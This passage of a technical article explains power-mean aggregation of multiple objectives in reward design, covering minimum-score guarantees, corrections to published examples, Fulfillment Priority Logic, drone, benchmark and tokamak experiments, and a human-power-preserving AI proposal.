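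A designer could have good reason to reject separability. Speed is arguably worth less in a robot that runs into people, so the right trade-off between speed and energy would depend on safety. Fan and colleagues count ordered weighted averages, which can violate separability, among the reasonable alternatives to power means.

Symmetry is also easier to defend for people than for objectives, because there is a moral case for counting two people equally but not for counting energy use equally with injuries. Cousins's version of the axioms allows weights, which changes (1/n) Σ xᵢ^p to Σ wᵢxᵢ^p. In that work the weights usually represent the sizes of groups of people, so a designer combining objectives still has to find them some other way.

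Scale invariance covers only a change of scale common to all objectives. Fan and colleagues point out that the geometric mean's ranking also stays the same when one objective's scores are multiplied by 10 for every system. The arithmetic mean's ranking stays the same when a constant is added to one objective's scores for every system. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) reports that, under mild conditions, only the sum combines this last property with symmetry, separability, a weak Pigou-Dalton principle and a requirement that unanimous improvements count. Power means with other exponents have neither property, so they depend on the objectives already sharing a meaningful scale.

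The effect of a power mean also depends on whether higher or lower values are better. Many machine-learning systems record losses, where lower is better. To protect the worst-off objective, the designer then minimises a power mean with an exponent above 1. Cousins shows that, except for the arithmetic mean and the worst case, this is not generally equivalent to subtracting each loss from 1 and maximising a power mean of the results. Suppose system A's score on avoiding people falls from 0.05 to 0. Its geometric mean falls from 0.53 to 0. Measured as losses, with p = 2, the same drop raises the mean only from 0.43 to 0.45, so a designer who starts from error rates gets a rule with no special response to total failure.

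The axioms do not determine which exponent below 1 to use. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in the exponent p can sometimes produce very different policies. They propose computing a short menu of policies and leaving the choice to the people responsible. For every exponent up to 1, at least one policy on the menu comes close to the best attainable. For a health programme that had to ration its contacts with patients, three policies were enough at the 60% standard. The policies differed in how they treated age groups and levels of education, and staff can probably judge those differences more easily than an exponent.

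### Preserving human power

In a proposal for aligning AI systems, Heitzig and Potham apply axioms of this kind twice and get opposite answers. They want an AI system to preserve and increase people's power, which they define as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system does not try to learn what anyone wants. For each person and each goal that person might have, it estimates a capability between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the person would attain the goal, discounted for delay. It then combines the capabilities across each person's goals, and then combines the results across people.

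In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) raise a person's capability for each goal to a power ζ greater than 1 and add up the results. High capabilities then count more than proportionally, so the sum favors them instead of protecting the lowest. They do this because they prefer reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has two capabilities of 1, which total 2 at any ζ. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has four capabilities of 1/2, which total 2 at ζ = 1 but only 1 at ζ = 2. The preference makes sense because the goals are options, and a person who can reliably get what they choose does not suffer because other options are closed. A delivery robot's objectives are different, because it has to be both quick and safe.

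Raising capabilities to a power ζ greater than 1 was a design choice in 2025, but *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives it from a set of assumptions. The paper assumes symmetry between goals, monotonicity, separability and a reversed Pigou-Dalton principle, under which shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. It also assumes scale invariance, because delaying every goal equally multiplies all the capabilities by the same factor and should not change which situation is better. The candidates are then positive powers, logarithms and negative powers. Logarithms and negative powers are undefined at zero, which is a person's capability for any goal out of reach, so only positive powers remain. The reversed Pigou-Dalton principle then requires ζ to exceed 1.

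They favour ζ = 2 for its symmetry. Power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, so a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. If each of the k goals instead comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, as far below zero as full control is above it. The value of ζ also affects how many options a robot should offer an error-prone person. That number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right option. At β = 3 it is about 19 for ζ = 2 and about 10 for ζ = 3.

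Across people, the exponent is negative. If X is the sum for one person, the effective number of goals within reach, the system tries to minimize the total of X^(−ξ) over all people, with ξ greater than 0. The ordinary Pigou-Dalton principle would allow any exponent below 1, but Heitzig and Potham apply it to bits, the logarithm of X, which requires an exponent below 0. This rules out a geometric mean of X, which depends only on the average number of bits and so doesn't change when a bit moves from a powerful person to a weak one. Heitzig and Potham reach the same result from another axiom, which takes the ceiling on compensation as a premise by assuming that some losses to one person are too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.

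In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. Taking someone from two options to one raises that person's term from 1/2 to 1. Another person who already has at least two options contributes at most 1/2, so no gain to that person can offset the loss. But the protection holds only against one beneficiary. With ξ = 1, the system would take away one person's last choice if this moved two others from two options each to more than four each. The 2026 paper gives the general rule that gains to k others who start with two options each can never offset the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protection against three others therefore needs ξ = 2, and against eight billion, a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham concede that such aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

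The total over people is also a sum, not a mean, so each additional person with finite power makes it worse. A power mean avoids this by dividing by the number of people. The model treats the population as fixed, but Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics problems in very large settings.

There is little evidence about how such a system behaves. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from most of the cells. They used ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 and did not tell the robot which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment could not test the effect of the exponent applied across people.

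## The guaranteed minimum and its conditions

A power mean of n scores with a negative exponent p is at most n^(1/|p|) times the worst score. The worst score is therefore at least the mean divided by n^(1/|p|), but this guarantee is weak. If ten objectives have a harmonic mean of 0.9, we can infer only that none of them scores below 0.09.

El Mabsout and colleagues get a much better figure from the same information, because they also use the fact that no fulfilment exceeds 1. If n fulfilments have a power mean of y, then none of them is below

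(n(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p).

For ten objectives with a harmonic mean of 0.9, this comes to 0.474.

### Why the bound holds

Take a negative exponent p, let m be the lowest score, and raise every other score to 1. A power mean never falls when a score rises, so the new mean is at least y. The new scores are m and n − 1 ones, so their powers average (n − 1 + m^p)/n. A negative power reverses the order of two numbers, so a mean of at least y implies

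(n − 1 + m^p)/n ≤ y^p, and therefore m^p ≤ n(y^p − 1) + 1.

Undoing the power reverses the inequality again, and m is at or above the bound.

This bound, v, is the strongest guarantee that follows from y alone. A system that scores 1 on n − 1 objectives and v on the last has a power mean of exactly y, and v is always a possible score because y^p is at least 1. In the example, nine scores of 1 and one score of 0.474 have a harmonic mean of 0.9.

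El Mabsout and colleagues prove the bound slightly differently. They raise the other scores to 1, one at a time, and each time lower the worst score just enough to keep the mean at y. The worst score never rises and ends at v, so it must have started at v or above.

The geometric mean (p = 0) needs a separate argument. If the mean is y, the product of all n scores is y^n. The scores other than the worst multiply to at most 1, so the worst score is at least y^n. For ten objectives and a mean of 0.9, this minimum is 0.349.

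Both proofs assume that no score can exceed 1. If scores had no upper limit, a harmonic mean of 0.9 would guarantee only the original minimum of 0.09, and a geometric mean would guarantee no minimum above zero. A lower maximum raises the guaranteed minimum. If the designer knows that no objective can score above 0.95, replacing 1 with 0.95 in the same argument raises the harmonic guarantee from 0.474 to 0.61.

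### An error in the published example

El Mabsout and colleagues illustrate the bound with two objectives and p = −2. They state that an output of 0.9 guarantees a fulfilment of at least 0.38 on each objective, but their formula gives 0.825. Since 0.9^(−2) is 1.2346, the expression in the outer brackets is 2 × 0.2346 + 1 = 1.469, and 1/√1.469 is 0.825.

The figure of 0.38 is for an output of 0.5, where the expression in brackets equals 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 1/√7 ≈ 0.378.

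El Mabsout and colleagues presented the paper at IROS, a robotics conference, in October 2025. The 0.38 figure remains in the copy of the conference version on Boston University's website and in the revised preprint they posted that November. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, and the correct minimum is higher. But a reader who trusted the figure would conclude that a strict rule with a high score still lets one of two objectives fall to 0.38, which would make the method look much weaker than it is.

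### When the exponent matters

The formula gives these guaranteed minimums:

| Exponent p | 2 objectives, combined score 0.9 | 2 objectives, combined score 0.5 | 10 objectives, combined score 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.349 |
| −1 | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.474 |
| −2 | 0.825 | 0.378 | 0.547 |

The exponent hardly matters for two objectives with a high combined score. Moving from the arithmetic mean to p = −2 raises the guaranteed minimum by only 0.025 when the combined score is 0.9, because two scores that average 0.9 can't include a very low one. With a middling combined score or many objectives, the arithmetic mean allows a much lower score, and the choice of exponent determines how low a failing objective can be.

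With 100 objectives and a combined score of 0.9, the guaranteed minimum for each objective is about 0.20 at p = −2, 0.08 for the harmonic mean and 0.00003 for the geometric mean. With this many objectives, the geometric mean rules out a score of exactly zero but otherwise gives almost no protection.

With ten objectives and an exponent of about −7, a combined score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.7 on each objective. Since 0.9^(−7) is about 2.09, the formula gives (10 × 1.09 + 1)^(−1/7), or 0.70. No exponent can raise this guarantee above 0.9, because all ten objectives might score exactly 0.9.

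The designer could instead keep a milder exponent and require a higher combined score. The thresholds that guarantee at least 0.7 on each of ten objectives are 0.970 for the arithmetic mean, 0.965 for the geometric, 0.959 for the harmonic and 0.952 for p = −2. The choice of exponent matters even though these thresholds are close. A system that scores 0.95 on every objective fails all four, but it passes a threshold of 0.9 at p = −7, which offers the same guarantee. A stricter exponent therefore lets the designer exclude a serious failure without requiring near-perfect scores on the other objectives.

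The bound can also be far below the true worst score. System B scores 0.70 on all five objectives, but the formula gives a minimum of only 0.318. The bound is almost exact for System A, which has four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05. Its harmonic mean of 0.207 gives a minimum of 0.049, because its other scores are close to the perfect ones that the worst case assumes. Anyone who has the separate scores can look at the lowest one directly. The bound is for people who see only the combined score, or who have to set a threshold on it and want to know what passing guarantees about the lowest score.

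### Exponents for which the theorems fail

El Mabsout and colleagues state the bound for every real exponent, and *RRT^η* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, repeats this claim. The bound is correct for negative exponents, but for positive ones n(y^p − 1) + 1 can be negative, and the result then depends on the exponent.

At p = 1 the bound can be negative, as it was for system A, and a negative bound is true but useless. At p = 2, two objectives with a mean of 0.5 have no defined bound, because the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

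At p = 0.5 the theorem is false, because the outer power is 2 and squaring turns the negative number into a positive one. For five objectives with a power mean of 0.25, the expression is 5 × (0.5 − 1) + 1 = −1.5, and its square is 2.25. Every fulfilment would then have to be at least 2.25, which is impossible because the scale stops at 1.

Replacing any negative value with zero before taking the outer power fixes this. For a positive exponent, the guaranteed minimum is then zero whenever y is at or below (1 − 1/n)^(1/p), the power mean of n − 1 perfect scores and a zero. With ten objectives, this threshold is 0.9 for the arithmetic mean (p = 1) and 0.81 for p = 0.5.

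The proof by El Mabsout and colleagues fails at the step that requires a fall in the worst score to offset a rise in another score. For example, two scores of 0.2 have a power mean of 0.2 at p = 0.5. If one rises to 1, the mean is at least 0.25 even if the other drops to zero, so no fall in the second score can bring the mean back to 0.2.

This has little effect on the logic they build, whose rule for "and" allows only exponents of zero or below. *RRT^η* uses p = 1 for "or", where one good option is enough and the others need no minimum.

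Their other theorem, that a change in one score can always make up for a change in another, fails when the exponent is negative and a score falls. For example, if two scores are both 0.5, their reciprocals must add up to 4 to keep the harmonic mean at 0.5. If the first score falls to 0.2, its reciprocal is 5, so no positive value of the second score can restore the mean.

The first score can fall to 1/3 before the second can no longer compensate, because the second can rise to at most 1, which leaves a reciprocal of 3 for the first. This is also the guaranteed minimum in the table for two objectives, a score of 0.5 and p = −1. The two values agree because the guaranteed minimum is the point beyond which compensation is impossible. If a fulfilment between 0 and 1 could offset every fall, the worst score could sink to zero without changing the mean, and there would be no positive minimum to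 guarantee. The bound is useful because the other theorem, which says that such an offset always exists, is not true in general.

### Unequal weights

The proof needs only a small change when the objectives have different weights. Let the weights add up to 1, so that the combined score y satisfies y^p = Σ wᵢxᵢ^p, and consider an objective with weight w and score x. Raising all the other scores to 1 makes the weighted sum (1 − w) + w·x^p. For a negative exponent this is at most y^p, and solving for x gives

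x ≥ (1 + (y^p − 1)/w)^(1/p).

At p = 0 the guaranteed minimum is y^(1/w), and at p = 1 it is given by the earlier formula for a weighted arithmetic mean. Setting w = 1/n gives the original bound, so an objective with weight w has the same guaranteed minimum as one of 1/w equally weighted objectives.

An objective with a low weight therefore gets a weaker guarantee. At a combined score of 0.9, the harmonic mean guarantees at least 0.82 for an objective with a weight of 0.5, but only 0.31 for one with a weight of 0.05. For the geometric mean, the corresponding minimums are 0.81 and 0.12. If a designer gives a dangerous failure a small weight because it is rare, the guarantee against that failure is also the weakest. A more negative exponent shrinks the difference between the guarantees. In the limit, the mean becomes the minimum, and the sizes of the positive weights no longer affect the score.

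Combining scores in pairs can also introduce unequal weights unnoticed. In the logic of El Mabsout and colleagues, "and" combines two scores at a time, so a designer with three objectives may first combine speed with balance and then combine the result with safety. If both steps use the same exponent, safety has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/4 each. A harmonic mean of 0.9 then guarantees at least 0.82 on safety and 0.69 on speed and balance. Averaging all three in one step with equal weights would guarantee at least 0.75 on each. El Mabsout and colleagues point out that the grouping can change the combined value. It also changes the guarantees, which a designer who grouped the objectives for readability may not expect.

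Some control engineers choose the weights deliberately and want a different guarantee. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) gives each requirement a score that is positive when the system meets it and negative when it does not. It combines the scores using weighted geometric and power means into a smooth function that always has the same sign as the lowest score. A positive result means that the system meets every requirement, including those with small weights, but does not show by how much. A scale from 0 to 1 has no such line between meeting and failing a requirement unless the designer adds one.

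### From a high score to a working system

The bound is calculated from a combined score that a system has already achieved. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach that score, and sometimes the objectives make it impossible to reach.

El Mabsout and colleagues describe a toy system that shows this, although they use it for another purpose. Each of two objectives has a base value between 0 and 1, b₀ and b₁, which the optimiser can adjust. The fulfilments are b₀(1 − αb₁) and b₁(1 − αb₀), where α measures how strongly the objectives conflict. At α = 1 the product of the two fulfilments is b₀(1 − b₀) × b₁(1 − b₁). Since b₀(1 − b₀) and b₁(1 − b₁) are each at most 1/4, the geometric mean cannot exceed 0.25, and neither can any stricter power mean. The best balanced outcome is 0.25 on both objectives. A geometric mean of 0.9 would guarantee at least 0.81 on each objective, but this system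 cannot reach 0.9. The arithmetic mean can reach 0.5, with one objective completely fulfilled and the other at zero.

Even a high score may not guarantee everything a designer needs. In *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues trained neural networks to bring a simulated pendulum upright and to steer a simulated unicycle along a path. They wanted to prove that each system would settle at its target. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller makes this number shrink fast enough from every state in a region, the system converges to the target.

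To train the networks, they ran the controller from random starting states and scored each run by how far the number fell. They combined the scores in each batch using a power mean with p = −2, then took the geometric mean of that result and a score for the task. Training stopped when the average combined score over an epoch (one round of training) passed 0.98, or after a fixed number of epochs.

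The bound gives a fairly strong guarantee here. If a batch of 100 runs has a combined score of 0.98, its stability part is at least 0.98², or 0.960, so at p = −2 every run scored at least 0.33. On this scale, a run in which the number does not fall scores 0.01 or less, and a run that meets the target scores 0.9. Every run therefore made progress, and the worst got at least about a third of the way to the target.

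The threshold of 0.98 applied to the average over batches, so a single batch could have scored much lower. Training might also have stopped at the epoch limit before that average reached 0.98. A guarantee about 100 runs doesn't cover states those runs never reached.

After this training, Abdelgawad and colleagues used an exact solver to search the whole region for the worst violation of the condition, adjusted the networks, and repeated the search until no violation remained. Their proof of stability rests on this search rather than on the combined score. The preliminary training cut the average total time for the pendulum from about 34 minutes with the solver alone to under two minutes, which is strong evidence that the combined score is a good training target. The proof is still limited, because the solver worked with a neural-network model of the pendulum's motion.

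The bound also applies only to the fulfilments that go into the mean, and these may be estimates. *RRT^η* plans a robot's path by extending partial paths, and scores each requirement by its robustness, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when the path meets the requirement. While a path is incomplete, the planner knows only an interval that contains the final robustness. It converts the midpoint of this interval into a fulfilment from 0 to 1, where 0.5 corresponds to a robustness of 0, the line between meeting and breaking the requirement. If two requirements have a harmonic mean of 0.7, each fulfilment is at least 0.54, but the finished path could still break a requirement badly. For example, an interval from −0.6 to 1 gives a fulfilment of 0.6, although the final robustness could be as low as −0.6.

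If the maximum error is known, it can be subtracted from the guarantee. For example, if every fulfilment may be up to 0.1 too high, the guarantee of 0.825 for two objectives at p = −2 becomes 0.725 for the true scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of the error is usually unknown, because the algorithm learns its Q-values from experience and tends to overestimate them. Even a correct fulfilment may be an average over many moments, including some when the objective failed.

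## Fulfillment Priority Logic and the robot experiments

A guaranteed minimum is only useful if training can reach a high combined score. Much of the experimental evidence on whether a power mean helps with that comes from two robot studies at Boston University. The older one, from 2020, is about a racing drone.

### A drone trained on a geometric mean

The pilot sets how fast the drone should roll, pitch and yaw (turn left or right), and a controller converts those settings into commands for four motors about 730 times a second. Members of the same research group had already trained controllers for this drone with a system called Neuroflight, whose reward was the sum of five terms on very different scales. One term multiplied abrupt changes in the motor commands by 100, and another multiplied commands beyond the motors' limit by a billion. The controllers flew well in simulation, but only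 one of dozens was controllable on the real drone, and even that one made the motors oscillate and overheat.

Mysore and colleagues replaced the five terms with three kinds of score, each running from 0 to 1:

- Tracking: 1 minus the rotation error divided by 300 degrees per second, so an error of 30 scores 0.9 and an error of 300 or more scores 0.
- Smoothness: for each motor, 1 minus the change in its command since the previous step.
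- Thrust: for each motor, 1 minus the distance between its command and 0.34, roughly the level at which the drone hovers.

They merged the four smoothness scores with a geometric mean, did the same for thrust, and then took the geometric mean of smoothness, thrust and tracking. Because of this grouping, one motor's smoothness has a weight of 1/12 in the final score, while tracking has a weight of 1/3.

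Each geometric mean includes a small safeguard. For K scores r₁ to r_K, the formula is

(min(1, r₁ + ε) × … × min(1, r_K + ε))^(1/K)

where ε is a small positive constant that stops a single zero from cutting the whole reward to zero. If ε were 0.01, scores of 0, 1 and 1 would combine to 0.22.

Because this rule is a geometric mean, a policy can offset poor performance on one objective by doing better on another. Scores of 0.25 and 1 combine to 0.5, the same as two scores of 0.5. Mysore and colleagues' statement that the rule does not allow this is therefore too strong.

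They compared their controllers with the only Neuroflight controller that could fly and with a PID controller. A PID controller is the standard classical design, and it reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

| Controller | Tracking error in simulation (deg/s) | Tracking error in flight (deg/s) | Current draw in flight (amps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
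| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Geometric mean | 6.75 ± 2.13 | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 |

The improvement in tracking over Neuroflight, from 5.19 to 4.20, is smaller than the spread among the new controllers, so it could be due to chance. The drop in current is far too large to be due to chance, and it fits the motor recordings, where the main oscillation fell from about 330 to 130 cycles per second and became much weaker. Every new controller could fly, and training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. But the Neuroflight figures come from a single controller, and Mysore and colleagues had to limit its flights because the motors overheated.

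The aggregation rule was also only one of several changes from Neuroflight. Neuroflight's policy received the tracking error and the latest change in that error as inputs, and the new policy also received the drone's rotation rate and its own previous motor commands. Mysore and colleagues point out that a policy can learn to avoid abrupt changes in its commands only if it receives the previous ones, so this input alone might explain much of the smoother flight. They also replaced Neuroflight's training targets, which held one rotation rate for several seconds, with targets that varied continuously, more like a pilot's commands. No flight tested the new inputs and targets with a summed reward.

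The new controllers prioritised yaw, sometimes tracking roll and pitch less accurately as a result, and a large yaw command occasionally jolted the drone. The three axes shared a single tracking score, so the geometric mean did not penalise poor tracking on one axis separately from the other two.

### Four simulated benchmarks

Mysore and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule on four simulated tasks: a running robot called HalfCheetah, a four-legged robot called Ant, a single pendulum, and a two-part pendulum called Acrobot. With each of three learning algorithms, they trained some policies on a sum and others on a geometric mean, and scored all of them on both measures, which gave 24 comparisons.

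Training on the geometric mean gave less variable results than training on a sum in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and cut the variation by more than half in 13. It improved average scores less consistently. Policies trained on the geometric mean scored higher on the sum in 6 of 12 comparisons and higher on the geometric mean in 9 of 12. In the other three, policies trained on a sum scored higher on the geometric mean, although they weren't trained to maximize it.

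The worst result was for Ant with the algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Policies trained on the geometric mean averaged −138 on the sum, while those trained on the sum averaged 1,300. They also scored lower on the geometric mean, at 197 against 743. Mysore and colleagues found that these policies got stuck early in training. SAC also failed when they trained it only on the rescaled score for forward progress, so they blame the rescaling rather than the geometric mean. That seems right, but a designer using a power mean has to rescale the scores somehow. The Ant policies failed in much the same way each time, so both comparisons count among the 19 with lower variation.

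On HalfCheetah, two of the three algorithms scored higher on the sum when they trained on that sum. They did so by making the robot travel farther, which used more energy and pushed its joints to their limits. Whether a designer would accept that tradeoff may depend on whether they chose the weights deliberately or guessed them.

Acrobot gives the cleanest comparison because both groups trained on the same four rescaled scores, with no tuned weights, and differed only in the aggregation rule. The geometric mean produced higher averages with all three algorithms, on both measures. With SAC, for example, policies trained on the geometric mean averaged 736 on the sum, while those trained on the sum averaged 513. Mysore and colleagues observed that the policies trained on the sum got stuck in poor solutions that the others avoided. So training on a stricter rule can produce a better arithmetic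 mean than training on the arithmetic mean itself, at least on one small task. The variation fell in only three of the six Acrobot comparisons, which suggests that some of the greater consistency elsewhere came from the rescaling.

### Controlling plasma in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Plasma that touches the walls loses heat and may damage the vessel, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on a research tokamak in Lausanne, where the policies set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

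Each experiment had several objectives, such as keeping the plasma's current, position and shape close to their targets. Degrave and colleagues converted each error into a score from 0 to 1. They combined the scores with either a weighted geometric mean or a function called a smooth max, because both emphasize the worst score. They enforced hard limits separately. If the simulated plasma crossed one, for instance by needing too much current in a coil, the run ended and the policy received a large negative reward.

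Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula for the smooth max. For scores xᵢ with weights wᵢ it is

Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ).

At α = 0, this function is the weighted arithmetic mean. When α is negative, low scores get more weight, so the result moves toward the minimum, despite the function's name. With equal weights and α = −5, scores of 0.2 and 1 combine to 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the harmonic mean.

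Unlike a power mean, this function can fall when a score rises. With α = −5, scores of 0.2 and 0.6 combine to 0.25. If the second score improves to 1, the result drops to 0.21, because the better score loses most of its weight. Differentiating the formula shows that raising a score lowers the result whenever that score is more than 1/|α| above the combined score. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve any component but the worst, but it can also penalise such improvements.

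In a test of basic manoeuvres on the real machine, the controllers' typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape, well within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. This is good evidence that aggregation rules of this kind can work on difficult hardware. The experiments do not show that these rules beat a weighted sum, because no controller was trained on one. Degrave and colleagues caution that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma is lost. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate some kinds of disruption, they recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller.

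A later simulation illustrates how strict scoring can hinder learning. Tracey and colleagues trained controllers to form a "snowflake", a plasma shape in which two crossing points of the magnetic field lie close together. With the standard scoring, the average error in the position of these points was 0.67 centimetres. Using stricter scoring for position from the start raised the error to 1.20 centimetres and made the plasma current much less accurate. Training with the standard scoring first and the stricter scoring afterwards reduced the error to 0.29 centimetres, while additional training without the stricter scoring reduced it only to 0.54.

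Tracey and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the smooth max. Getting the plasma's outline right might have helped the policy learn how to place the crossing points, but improving the outline barely raised the reward while the position score was near zero. This explanation is reasonable, although they varied only the scoring and not α. On a simpler task, where the policy only had to hold a shape the plasma already had, strict scoring from the start worked best and cut the shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

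### The operators of Fulfillment Priority Logic

Five years after the drone study, two of its researchers worked with Abdelgawad to develop Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL), which lets a designer write the relations between objectives as a formula instead of a list of weights. Each basic term is a fulfilment between 0 and 1, and four operators combine or modify the terms. El Mabsout and colleagues define the operators as follows.

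The **And** operator takes the power mean of two fulfilments, with an exponent p of zero or below. Fulfilments of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.42 at p = 0 and 0.33 at p = −1.

**Not** subtracts a fulfilment from 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.1.

**Or** follows from the other two, since "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". For fulfilments of 0.9 and 0.2, the negations are 0.1 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is 0.28, and negating that gives 0.72. At p = −1 the result is 0.82. If either fulfilment is 1, the result is 1 however low the other is, so "or" guarantees no minimum for either. It suits a robot that may deliver a parcel to either the front door or the back door.

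El Mabsout and colleagues exclude positive exponents from both operators. If p = 1 were allowed, "and" and "or" would both be the arithmetic mean, because negating two scores, averaging them and negating the result gives the original average. The arithmetic mean therefore gives the same score whether a designer wants both objectives or would be content with either. In their toy system with two competing objectives, optimising the arithmetic mean had much the same effect as optimising "or", which raised the objective that started slightly ahead and sacrificed the other.

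The fourth operator is the **priority offset**, which makes an objective less urgent by raising its score before the power mean is taken. With a positive offset δ, a fulfilment u becomes

(u + δ)/(1 + δ).

An offset of δ = 0.5 leaves a fulfilment of 1 unchanged, raises 0.4 to 0.6 and raises 0 to 0.33. Since "and" puts the most pressure on the lowest score, training works first on objectives without an offset.

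Suppose a delivery robot has to be safe and save energy, with an offset of 0.5 on energy, and its energy fulfilment is 0. Under the geometric mean, a small gain in safety is worth more than an equal gain in energy until safety reaches 0.5. That threshold is 0.41 under the harmonic mean and 0.33 under the minimum. El Mabsout and colleagues compare this to lexicographic ordering, which gives one objective strict priority over another, but an offset gives a much weaker priority. When safety is at 0.4, a gain in safety is worth only 1.25 times as much as an equal gain in energy under the geometric mean. If energy were twice as easy to improve as safety, an algorithm that follows the steepest improvement would mostly improve energy.

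Offsets have a practical advantage over changing the rewards partway through training. The algorithm estimates a separate Q-value for each objective, and the offset affects only how it combines them, so it does not have to relearn anything when priorities shift. When Tracey and colleagues gradually tightened the scoring during training for the tokamak, the shape error was 0.49 centimetres, not clearly better than the 0.57 they got with the standard scoring. They suspect that the estimated Q-values lagged behind the changing reward.

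### The LunarLander formula

LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft that has to come down gently on a landing pad. Its standard reward adds up terms for distance, speed and angle, gives 10 points for leg contact, subtracts 0.3 times the use of the main engine and 0.03 times the use of the side engines, and finishes with 100 points for a safe landing or −100 for a crash. El Mabsout and colleagues replaced all this with a single "and" over five fulfilments:

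near AND [very near]₀.₁ AND [legs down]₀.₁ AND [landed]₀.₁ AND [fuel saved]₀.₅

The subscripts are the offsets. The lander is meant to learn first to approach the pad, then to position itself precisely and touch down, and only then to save fuel.

The offsets also keep zeros from stalling the training. Early on, the lander may have fulfilments of 0.3 for being near, 0.9 for fuel, and 0 for the other three objectives. The geometric mean is then 0, and it stays at 0 even if the lander gets a little nearer. With the offsets, the three zeros become 0.09, the fuel score becomes 0.93, and the combined score is 0.18. Any improvement in the approach then raises the combined score. The offset serves the same purpose as the small constant ε in the drone's reward.

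The cost is a weaker guarantee. If the combined score guarantees that an objective's raised score is at least v, its true fulfilment is only sure to be at least (1 + δ)v − δ, or 0 if that is negative. For a combined score of 0.9 on LunarLander, the guaranteed minimums are:

| Objective | Offset | Total failure counts as | Minimum with geometric mean | Minimum with harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
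| Near | none | 0 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Very near, legs down, landed | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Fuel saved | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

El Mabsout and colleagues write that the "and" ensures the lander must ultimately satisfy every objective. But under the geometric mean, a lander that wastes as much fuel as possible and does everything else perfectly still scores 0.80, so only a score above 0.80 requires it to save any fuel. That may be acceptable for fuel, but a designer shouldn't put a large offset on an objective whose failure would be dangerous.

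### Negative offsets and squared terms

FPL also allows negative offsets, down to −1, which should make an objective more urgent. The general formula is

(u + max(δ, 0))/(1 + δ).

With δ = −0.5, the numerator is u and the denominator is 0.5, so the formula doubles the fulfilment. A fulfilment of 0.8 becomes 1.6, which is outside the range from 0 to 1, and negating it gives −0.6. At δ = −1, the formula divides by zero.

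The effect on priorities is wrong too. Under the harmonic mean, doubling a score makes the objective less urgent, when it should become more urgent. Under the geometric mean, doubling one score multiplies every combined score by the same factor, so priorities don't change. Dividing by 1 + |δ| instead would keep every score on the scale, make the objective more urgent under the harmonic mean and leave the treatment of positive offsets unchanged. A fulfilment of 0.8 with an offset of −0.5 would then become 0.53. But priorities under the geometric mean would still not change, and perfect fulfilment with that offset would count as only 0.67, so the combined score could never reach 1. The conference version by El Mabsout and colleagues contains the same formula as the preprint. This doesn't affect their results, because the formulas they tested have no negative offsets.

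Those formulas include a squared score, which the four operators cannot produce. The pendulum formula uses "and" to combine the square of the angle fulfilment with the fulfilment for low motor effort. The square is there to emphasise the angle. Under the geometric mean, squaring a score has the same effect on priorities as doubling its weight. It also lowers a fulfilment of 0.8 to 0.64, the same result the paper objects to in fuzzy logic. The designer therefore still has to tune numbers in FPL, choosing offsets, exponents and sometimes squares, although these have a clearer meaning than most reward weights.

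### How Balanced Policy Gradient trains a robot

To train policies on FPL formulas, El Mabsout and colleagues modified an existing algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). DDPG trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy and chooses an action in each state, and the critic estimates the Q-value of that action. The modified algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient (BPG), repeats four steps.

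1. The robot acts in the simulator while the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's parameters, so that the robot tries different behaviour. The algorithm stores every step, with a separate reward from 0 to 1 for each objective.
2. After each run, the algorithm looks back at every step and calculates the discounted fulfilment that the robot actually achieved from there on. If a time limit cut the run short, the calculation assumes that the last rewards would have continued for ever.
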